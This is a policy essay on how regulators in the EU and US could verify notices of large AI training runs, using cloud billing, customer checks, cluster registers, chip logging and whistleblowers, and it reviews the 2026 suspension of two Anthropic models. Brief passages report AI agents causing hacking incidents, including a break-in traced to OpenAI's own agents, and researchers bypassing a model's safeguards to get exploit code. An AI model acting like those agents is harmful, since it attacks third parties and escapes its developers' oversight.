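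The Act accepts an estimate of energy use, which weakens this check. If a developer multiplies its chip-hours by a standard wattage, it only repeats the chip-based count in different units. A reading from the electricity supplier would be more independent, but it may cover a whole site, including offices and chips that serve customers. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) add in *Governing Through the Cloud* that a chip's power use doesn't rise in proportion to the calculations it performs. The estimate therefore needs adjusting for each type of machine.

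### What a cloud company can see

When a developer rents chips, the cloud company's bills separately record how many the developer used and for how long. Heim and colleagues consider this billing data very difficult or impossible for customers to alter. Customers can more easily fake details about their identity.

Billing records give only an upper bound on the size of a run, so they are better for clearing a small customer than for proving that a large one has broken the rules. A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days can perform at most 2.6 × 10^24 operations at the ordinary 16-bit speed, or twice that with 8-bit numbers, and so can't have passed the European threshold on those chips. With 20,000 chips, the 16-bit maximum is 5.1 × 10^25. A developer who rented that many and declared 8 × 10^24 might be lying, or might have spent most of the time on experiments and on answering users'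 questions.

To narrow the range, the cloud company would have to work out what the chips were doing. In 2024, large-scale pre-training was fairly recognisable because it used tens of thousands of chips at a steady load, with regular patterns of communication between them and little traffic to the outside world. Heim and colleagues interviewed six cloud companies and found that they often already collect this kind of data to run their services better.

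Automatic classification is less dependable. Heim and colleagues cite software that distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy, using data from more than 3,000 jobs. But researchers had produced most data of this kind under controlled conditions. Even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer. If a cloud company had 2,000 large jobs, ten of them reportable runs, that error rate would produce about 100 false alarms. The company would need to ask customers what they were doing and follow up the doubtful cases.

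The assessment also covers only pre-training and inference. Large reinforcement learning runs, which have become important, mix the two, so they may be harder to recognise.

A customer might also spread its work over several suppliers, leaving each with an incomplete record. Heim and colleagues suggest recording how fast a customer can compute as well as how much computing it does in total, so that an unusually large cluster attracts attention before the total does. Even then, a cloud company can't see which data the customer trained on or which safety tests it ran. Some recent chips have a protected area that might one day let a customer prove such facts without revealing anything else, but nobody had fully tested this in commercial use when the study appeared.

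### Data centres abroad and data centres the developer owns

About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues. The Commission would therefore need help from other governments, above all the American one, or would have to enforce European law against foreign cloud companies. Erben and colleagues suggest a modest alternative in which a developer asks its cloud company for the usage data and submits it as proof. This avoids the argument over confidentiality because the customer has consented, but it works only for developers who gain from having their reports believed.

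Who owns a data centre is a harder problem for checking reports than where it is. Many of the most advanced developers run their own data centres or have an exclusive partnership with a company that does. Meta trains on its own chips, so the cloud provider's record of a Meta run would also come from Meta. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply when a company supplies computing to itself, which would at least create a record that investigators could demand later. But both accounts would still come from the same source unless an outside auditor had access to the machines.

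### Asking cloud companies who their customers are

An undeclared run leaves no reported figure to check, so the search has to start with who could have carried it out. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes rules for cloud companies like those that require banks to establish who their customers are. The companies would identify anyone renting more than a certain amount of computing power, keep records and report high-risk customers. The threshold would change over time to avoid burdening developers who aren't working at the frontier.

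The United States came close to adopting part of this. In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that the companies would also have had to report any transaction they knew could result in a foreign customer training a large model that might be used for malicious hacking. "Knowledge" would have included awareness of a high probability, so a company couldn't have avoided reporting by ignoring strong signs.

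The proposal received 522 comments. Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* reports a worry that honest developers would move to foreign cloud companies to avoid the checks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advised BIS to go ahead only with customer identification for now. The reporting duty would have required BIS to decide which models had dangerous potential, which is much harder than verifying a customer's identity.

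BIS doesn't seem to have finalized the rule or formally withdrawn it. The rule rested on a 2021 order from Trump's first term and on Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists it as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. Even if it took effect, the rule would cover only foreign customers, so it couldn't reveal an undeclared run by an American company on an American cloud.

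Export controls have since brought back customer checks. On 19 November 2026 BIS published a rule on remote access to advanced chips, effective that day. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will give companies from China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre has such customers. If the data centre won't provide the information, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

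The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". BIS calculates this by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. At 40% of peak speed, that many chips would take about 13 months to perform the 10^25 operations of a European-size run. Any covered customer with enough computing power to complete such a run in a few months would therefore be well above the threshold.

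Under the rule, BIS adds up the computing power a customer uses across linked data centres, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). The rule also covers intermediaries that train models for a restricted company.

None of this produces a notice of a training run. Suppliers learn who the end customers are but not what they are training, and American developers aren't the target. The legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to say its export rules didn't cover the sale of computing time, and had supported a bill to change that, which Congress hasn't passed. Still, the rule shows that a government can oblige suppliers to ask about customers in other countries, as long as those suppliers want to keep selling American chips.

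### Mapping the large clusters

A regulator could also keep a list of every cluster big enough for a reportable run. Owners sometimes disclose this information themselves. Erben and colleagues note that Meta announced the purchase of 350,000 H100s. The 2023 US executive order would have required owners of very large clusters to report them, and Erben and colleagues also suggest requiring chip sellers to disclose large sales.

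How useful the list would be depends on the threshold. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 operations needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% of peak speed. That looks too high, because about 38,000 would be enough at the ordinary 16-bit speed. By either estimate, few companies have enough chips. A run at the European threshold of 10^25 would need only about 3,800, roughly 1% of the number Meta announced, so a European list would be much longer. It would also provide little information about Meta, which could carry out many such runs at once.

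Satellite images can help find unreported clusters. A large AI data centre needs buildings, cooling equipment and a heavy power connection, all of which are hard to hide. Epoch AI tracks the largest sites, such as xAI's Colossus 2, and estimates their power capacity. Assuming, as before, roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a 200-megawatt site could hold about 140,000 H100s. Running at 40% of peak, those chips would pass 10^26 operations in about three weeks.

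Satellite images cannot show whether the chips in a data center are training one large model, training fifty small ones or answering customers' questions. Erben and colleagues would use government surveillance only as a last resort, for high-risk companies suspected of persistent fraud. That seems reasonable for intelligence work, but too cautious for satellite images of buildings that their owners have already announced in press releases.

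Any register will miss chips that leave the legal market. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes the researcher Erich Grunewald as saying that some smuggled shipments contain 10,000 chips and go straight into a data centre. Running at 40% of peak performance, 10,000 H100s would pass the European threshold in about a month. Transformer adds that BIS has had very few resources to catch smugglers.

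The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would make companies verify where exported chips are. In one method, a server at a known location sends a signal to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server.

The chip industry's trade association objected in March 2026 that the requirements were new, untested and possibly unworkable. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that NVIDIA representatives told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, in private but never in writing, that of course they could track the chips. NVIDIA hasn't confirmed this account. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that on 3 December the last committee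 chairman whose approval was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence legislation. The bill isn't law yet. If it passes, the American government will have better information about where exported chips are, but not about what they compute.

### Working backwards from a model's abilities

Larger runs generally produce better models, so a regulator might try to infer compute from test scores. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating any model that does unusually well for its reported compute. The Commission could do this for any model on the market without seeing its code.

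The relation between a model's score and its training compute is too loose to support an accusation of false reporting. Kimi K2.5 matches models trained with far more compute, so a regulator estimating compute from its score would suspect Moonshot of hiding most of the run, though better methods are a more likely explanation. As training becomes more efficient, each new generation of models will look suspicious unless the regulator keeps updating its estimates of how much compute a given score requires. This method would also miss a very large run that produced a mediocre model.

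Outside researchers can seldom tell whether a developer has filed a false report or failed to file one. They estimate compute from a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, or from reports about the developer's chips, but companies have published little of this information for the leading closed models of 2026. A journalist who obtained one of these companies' notices would have no good independent figure to compare it with.

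### People who know about the run

A training run on tens of thousands of chips involves engineers, data-centre staff and contractors, any of whom might know that a notice was false or missing. The AI Office has opened a secure inbox for reports from people with a professional connection to a model provider, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). They can write in any EU language and stay anonymous while they follow the progress of their report and answer the Office's questions.

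The anonymous inbox matters because the other routes are poorly suited to this problem. The general complaints tool does not cover model providers' duties. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about breaches of Articles 53 to 55, but the duty to notify is in Article 52. Neither route is anonymous.

EU law protects whistleblowers against retaliation, and the AI Act extends that protection to people who report breaches of the Act. It is less clear how much this would help an engineer dismissed in California. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals this autumn is unlikely to have encouraged anyone to report. A cloud company's staff could also report what they saw, but Help Net Security's description of the tool doesn't make clear whether they count as connected to the developer.

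Insiders can reveal facts that the other checks don't provide, such as the date managers decided on a run or an internal estimate that differs from the one in the notice. But a regulator can't count on receiving such reports, and has to investigate any it gets, since employees can be mistaken or have a grievance.

### Logging on the chip itself

The most ambitious proposal is to record evidence of training on the chips themselves. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes chips that occasionally copy the part of a model held in their memory and store a short digital fingerprint of it. Inspectors would later read the fingerprints from a sample of chips, and the developer would have to show which training run each one came from. A fingerprint that matched no declared run would point to an undeclared one. Governments would also have to track the chips from the factory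 so that inspectors knew which ones to examine.

Sampling keeps the work manageable. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and uses 16,384 of them, as Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B, in an undeclared run. If every chip in the run has kept a usable log, inspectors who pick 20 chips at random have a 97% chance of finding at least one from that run. If the run used only 1,000 chips, the chance falls to 18%, and inspectors would need to examine about 300 chips to reach 95%. Shavit notes that the sample has to grow as chips get faster and training methods improve, because developers can then train an equally capable model with fewer chips.

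Logging also slows training, because when one chip pauses to copy its memory, thousands of others may have to wait. Different training programs store the model in different parts of the memory, which makes it hard to make a chip copy the right part.

In 2025, Erben and colleagues wrote that the technology for such a system wasn't available. The nearest thing in 2026 is probably NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, a tool for data-centre operators. Converge Digest reports that the tool collects data on how busy the chips are, their power draw and their memory use, and checks that they are running approved internal software. A regulator with those figures could make a good chip-based count. But the tool isn't known to store fingerprints of the model, so it couldn't link the work to a particular run.

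NVIDIA announced on 30 November that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use the Fleet Intelligence tool, so that the Commerce Department can audit which chips they have and where. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is fewer than a third of the chips Meta alone announced. The audits are meant to catch smuggling, but a government could start from the same data to verify training runs.

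### What a regulator could expect to catch today

The best argument that evasion would be detected is that few companies are involved. BIS estimated that no more than 15 were above its reporting thresholds. Their rivals watch them closely, their data centres are visible in satellite images, and they advertise their best models. If one of them released a flagship model in Europe without notifying the Commission, the Commission would learn of it from the public release and could demand the training records that day. It should catch nearly every such failure, but only after training had ended.

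It should also catch most gross mistakes in a declared figure, such as a count that uses the wrong chip speed and is inconsistent with the model's design, or one that omits a whole stage of training. Companies have little reason to lie about a leading model because the Commission can classify it based on its abilities. A false figure would at most delay that classification, and it would add another breach.

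A moderate understatement near the threshold is much harder to prove, because honest counts can differ by as much. It is also difficult to prove that a notice was late, because the date the developer knew the model would pass the threshold may appear only in internal documents.

The Commission would be least likely to discover a large training run when the developer uses the resulting model only internally. The developer already owns a large enough cluster, so neither a register nor a satellite image would show anything new. No customer would test the model, and no outside cloud company would have billing records for the run. Unless the run led to an incident, the Commission would probably learn of it only if an employee reported it, and might then find that the law hadn't clearly required a notice.

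## What governments can do with the information

A notice of a training run is useful if it leads officials to do something earlier or differently. An agency that would test each model on the day its developer offers access, with or without a notice, gains nothing from learning of the run three months earlier. The proposed uses require very different amounts of warning, and most also require a legal power that the duty to notify doesn't provide.

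| Use | Warning needed | Legal power needed | What a bare notice contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling tests and staff | About four weeks with existing tests, five months or more for a demanding new one | Access to the model, by law or agreement | A likely finishing date, if the form asks for one |
| Warning agencies that defend networks or public health | Weeks or months before release | Permission to share confidential reports | A reason to prepare, but no particular danger |
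| Checking the security of model weights | Ideally before training starts | A right to ask about security and inspect it | The fact that there will soon be something to steal |
| Asking follow-up questions | Enough for answers to arrive while plans can change | Power to compel answers | An occasion to ask |
| Tracking the pace of the field | None, if notices arrive regularly | The duty to notify | The size and date of each run |

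Early notice helps most with security. A developer saves copies of the model throughout training, so protection has to be in place from the first weeks. An inspector can check who enters the building and how the company stores those copies without knowing what the model will be able to do. The American proposal of 2024 would have included questions about security. The EU's two-week notice doesn't, though Article 55 of the AI Act separately requires developers to protect the largest models and the infrastructure they run on.

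A government that has been notified of a training run still needs access to the model to test it. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that by May 2026 the European Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, but still had no agreement on access. The UK AI Security Institute had already tested the model, even though the UK had no notification law.

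Mythos also shows what network defenders need. When Anthropic introduced the model in April, it worked with American security agencies and gave access first to 12 technology and financial companies, then to about 40 more, so they could find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers found them (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). A bank couldn't have learned which program to repair from a notice that somebody was training a very large model. But a cyber agency might have responded to the notice by hiring people, or a health agency by having biologists ready for the tests. Kolt and colleagues suggest sending cyber and biological reports directly to the agencies that specialise in them, which would save a step.

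The easiest use of the notices is to track how fast training runs are growing. Outsiders estimate the size of a run after the model comes out, while officials with notices would have the figure perhaps six months sooner. If the largest reported run had been growing 4.6-fold a year and then only doubled, officials would see the slowdown before any of the models existed. This could improve slow decisions, such as whether to raise a threshold or how many testers to budget for next year.

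### The Commission's first questions

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules as well as receive notices. If a developer's documents are insufficient, it can evaluate the model. According to Mondaq, it can also order corrective measures or, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU. A company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

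Two days before those powers began, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their hacking incidents before the public knew. According to the Indian Express, one official said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up more formally. OpenAI can't have told the Commission more than about a day before the public, because it announced the Hugging Face break-in the day after tracing it to its own agents.

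The formal follow-up came in late August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but that was a Saturday, so the earlier date is probably right.

One set of questions covered the security of models, independent testing and how companies monitor their models after release. The other, sent to companies that hadn't published the required summary of their training data, covered how they comply with copyright rules. According to Mondaq, the figure of more than 30 companies counts only those that received the copyright questions, and the Commission hasn't named the recipients of the safety questions. Neither set, as publicly described, covered the size or timing of a training run.

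In October Punto Informatico reported that the Commission had opened an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. This was probably not a formal investigation. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said in November that the Commission always begins with requests for information and may open investigations later.

On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe and which models were responsible. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said that companies had answered the first requests and that the Office was analysing the replies. Both companies had reported incidents to the Office, she said, but it lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. Sometimes the companies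 didn't know what their agents were doing. By early December the Commission doesn't seem to have published any findings, ordered any corrective measures or fined anyone over the incidents.

After a year of notices, several briefings and a round of formal questions, the Commission still couldn't count the incidents. Better notices would have fixed only a small part of this. A list of the models each company had in training or under test would have helped the Office identify which models were responsible and ask about a particular model by name, but it couldn't have revealed incidents that the developer hadn't noticed.

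Some of the remaining difficulty is political. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and threatened serious consequences. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes Chloé Touzet of the advocacy group SaferAI, who wanted the Commission to use its powers early and concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. She expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years, and in the four months so far the Commission has asked questions.

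### The suspension of two Anthropic models

The American government had no notification law in June 2026, but it knew a good deal about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two models it forced off the market. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted partners doing defensive security work.

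On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report on the letter carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

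Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, says the government helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified officials of the release date several times and that they hadn't objected. Other reports suggest that some officials were already worried. According to Herrera and Nolan, The Washington Post found that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Trust had suffered because Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 foreign and domestic partners that the government had approved for Mythos.

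The information officials received after the release was narrower. Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards that got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on a call with the White House on 11 June and then spoke to the Treasury Secretary. The next day the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act, and the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m.

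The two sides disagree about those hours. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that a source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic had at first dismissed the problem, while a source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the technique. If so, the haste would make more sense. Lutnick did not mention this suspicion in the letter, and Anthropic says he gave no specific details of the security concern.

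Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, gave Congress the government's fullest public explanation of the decision on 14 July. He said that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he said that such work belonged to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. He didn't publish the evaluation. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency. But Anthropic has a strong interest in presenting CAISI's opinion favourably, and doesn't say when CAISI formed it.

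### Why the government used export controls

No official seems to have publicly explained the choice of export law, but the alternatives were poor. Trump's executive order of 2 June, which invited developers to share models before release, gave nobody the power to block one. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites multiple sources who said officials had made clear to Anthropic that Fable would be the order's first test case. When persuasion failed, the department could use an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. The department could issue such a letter within a day and, Kessler said, without the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which an ordinary licence decision requires.

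Its legal basis was weak. Lutnick relied on one provision that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and another that covers exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. For years BIS had also advised that letting a foreigner use software over the internet, without handing over the code, wasn't an export. It is also odd to exclude all foreigners under a rule about the intelligence services of a few countries.

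Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's likely defence, that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by asking it enormous numbers of questions. It finds the argument strained, because the same rules don't treat releasing a finished program as releasing its source code just because a skilled person could reconstruct the code from the program. A customer sued on 23 June.

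On 18 June, six days after the ban, four members of Congress from both parties sent Lutnick a letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked which tests the decision was based on, who had run them, whether other public models had the same ability, and when anyone had first raised the concern with Anthropic. They also asked what the company would have to do to get the restriction lifted. A developer needs answers to these questions before it releases a model.

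Anthropic said that several weaker models, including a Chinese open-weight one, could find the same flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company nevertheless trained a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick let selected partners use Mythos again, writing that the company had committed to work with the government on standards and releases. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and users had both models back the next day, after 19 days.

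A compulsory notice of the training run, sent months earlier, would have changed very little. Officials already knew about the model and its release date, and had tested its safeguards. The notice could not have included Amazon's finding, which concerned a safeguard that the developer adds after training. The government lacked an agreed standard for how serious a bypass must be before it acts, and a lawful procedure for acting. Anthropic has since proposed such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it.

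Early information did change another release that month. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June a second developer, which it doesn't name, said it had shown its next models to the government and would release them first to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. This is close to what supporters of notification hope for, but the information that changed the release was about what finished models could do.

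### Who would read the notices

The AI Office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of that unit's staff have technical backgrounds. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reports that, around the start of August, the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. It can also call on a panel of 60 outside scientists. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

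Reading notices takes little time, but an agency that wants to act on them will soon run out of people to test the models. Suppose 20 people do nothing but assess models for 44 weeks a year, which gives 880 person-weeks of work. If checking a notice takes two people one week, they could check 440 notices a year. If a proper evaluation takes five people ten weeks, they could do 17. These inputs are guesses, but any plausible ones would give the same pattern.

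In the United States, the work would be split between two agencies. BIS has many more people than the other, and would have received the reports under the 2024 proposal. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) asked Congress to raise the budget of its enforcement unit from $122 million to $301 million and its positions from 299 to 669, saying that the staff already had more cases and leads than they could handle. He also asked for $11.7 million and 38 positions for engineers and technical experts, who would investigate smuggling and advise on export licences. None of the posts he described is for studying training runs.

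CAISI has the relevant expertise, but few figures on its staff and budget are public. That makes it hard to judge Kessler's assurance that the government assesses frontier models independently. At the same hearing, he said he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security", so BIS is unlikely to revive the reporting rule on its own.

### Secrets, paperwork and false comfort

A collection of notices would interest foreign intelligence services. The EU's minimum notice, an estimate of compute and an explanation of it, reveals a company's plans but not much of its technology. A collection of the much longer reports that Kolt and colleagues propose would help these services copy or attack several companies at once. Giving governments access to the models themselves increases the risk further. When a journalist asked in May how the Commission would protect any model it received,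 its spokesman said only that it would take the necessary precautions, The Decoder reports.

Dividing the reports between specialised agencies would limit what a thief could get from any one of them, but each extra agency is another place to break into. The simplest protection is to collect less. Officials could keep only the date, size and location of a run on file and read the sensitive details at the developer's office. Secrets can still get out, as when Bloomberg published Lutnick's confidential letter to Anthropic four days after he sent it, though it is unclear who leaked it.

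The paperwork is a smaller problem than the trade associations suggested in 2024. Even if BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year for 15 companies was ten times too low and each hour cost $200, reporting would cost $10 million a year, or about $670,000 per company, which is less than 1% of the cost of a $100 million training run. Duplication is a stronger complaint, because a developer may soon have to report to the EU, California, New York and the US federal government on different forms and dates. A common form would solve much of this, as would two reports a year and standard questions, which companies requested from BIS.

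Companies have more reason to fear how officials might use the answers. A developer that reports a weakness frankly and then loses its main product for 19 days will be more guarded in its next report. In 2024, OpenAI asked for limits on the use of reported information. A sensible rule would let officials act on a report only under published criteria and after giving the company a chance to reply. The rule would need an exception for emergencies, and the government would have to justify using it.

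The harm from false reassurance is harder to estimate. A company can truthfully announce that it notified the authorities, and customers may take this to mean that the authorities approved. Officials can make the same mistake. If Anthropic's account is right, they received repeated notice of Fable's release and raised no objection, then treated the model as an emergency three days after it came out. An agency could reduce the risk by stating on every receipt that it has checked nothing, and by publishing a list of the models it has tested. Kolt and colleagues also propose giving safety reports to independent experts, who could tell officials when a reassuring report leaves out important information.

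### Acting early or only in an emergency

Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI companies, welcomed the FRONTIER Act in July. Its main request was that the government have more tools to make companies close gaps in their safety measures early, instead of "only once a catastrophe is imminent" (Fathom, 2026). The bill as introduced would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model at that point.

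No report sent before training could show that a catastrophe is imminent, so a government that can only stop training when a catastrophe is imminent could do nothing with the report except wait. A milder power, such as ordering better security, would give the report a use. An official who read that a company planned a very large run, and found that it protected the model's weights poorly, could order improvements by the starting date without stopping the run.

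Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act, by contrast, would allow a suspension only by court order and only in an extreme case. The best argument for these limits is the company's experience in June. When a few officials hold a broad power, they can use it against one company overnight, on evidence that nobody else can examine, while rivals with similar models carry on. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Anthropic has said it accepts a government power to block unsafe releases if the process is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. Still, The News observes that the draft sets a high bar and comes from a company it would regulate.

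The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Fathom's complaint is about small corrections made early and the case for a narrow power is mostly about suspensions. A law could allow officials to order a security repair or an extra test on modest evidence, with a right of appeal, while keeping the high standard for taking a model away from its users. It couldn't rely on the good will that the June order assumes. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary path, so the path is not entirely voluntary, and the rules are no clearer.

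### How to tell whether notices help

Nobody has publicly identified a case in which notice of a training run improved a government decision. The Commission may know of some, since the notices are confidential. A convincing case would need a dated notice, an action that followed from it, and some reason to think that officials wouldn't have acted without it. For example, the AI Office might receive a notice in January of a planned run, ask in February how the company would contain its agents, and see the company repair its test environment before starting in March.

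Agencies could also test, with little effort, whether the notices affect their work. Before opening a quarter's notices, officials would write down which models they expected and which tests they planned. After reading the notices, they would record any changes to those plans. If the notices rarely changed the plans because officials already knew about every run from the companies or the press, the case for collecting them would be much weaker.

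Comparing countries would help a little. Britain tests models early by agreement and receives no compulsory notices. If the Commission's testers were ready on release day more often than Britain's, notification might be part of the reason, although the British institute's greater experience would bias the comparison against notification.

The Commission already has more than a year of notices, and it could begin by publishing annual figures that reveal no company's secrets. These could show how many notices it received, how many days before or after the start of training they arrived, and how many led to a question, a test or a change by the developer. It could also report how often it first learned of a model or an incident from a newspaper.
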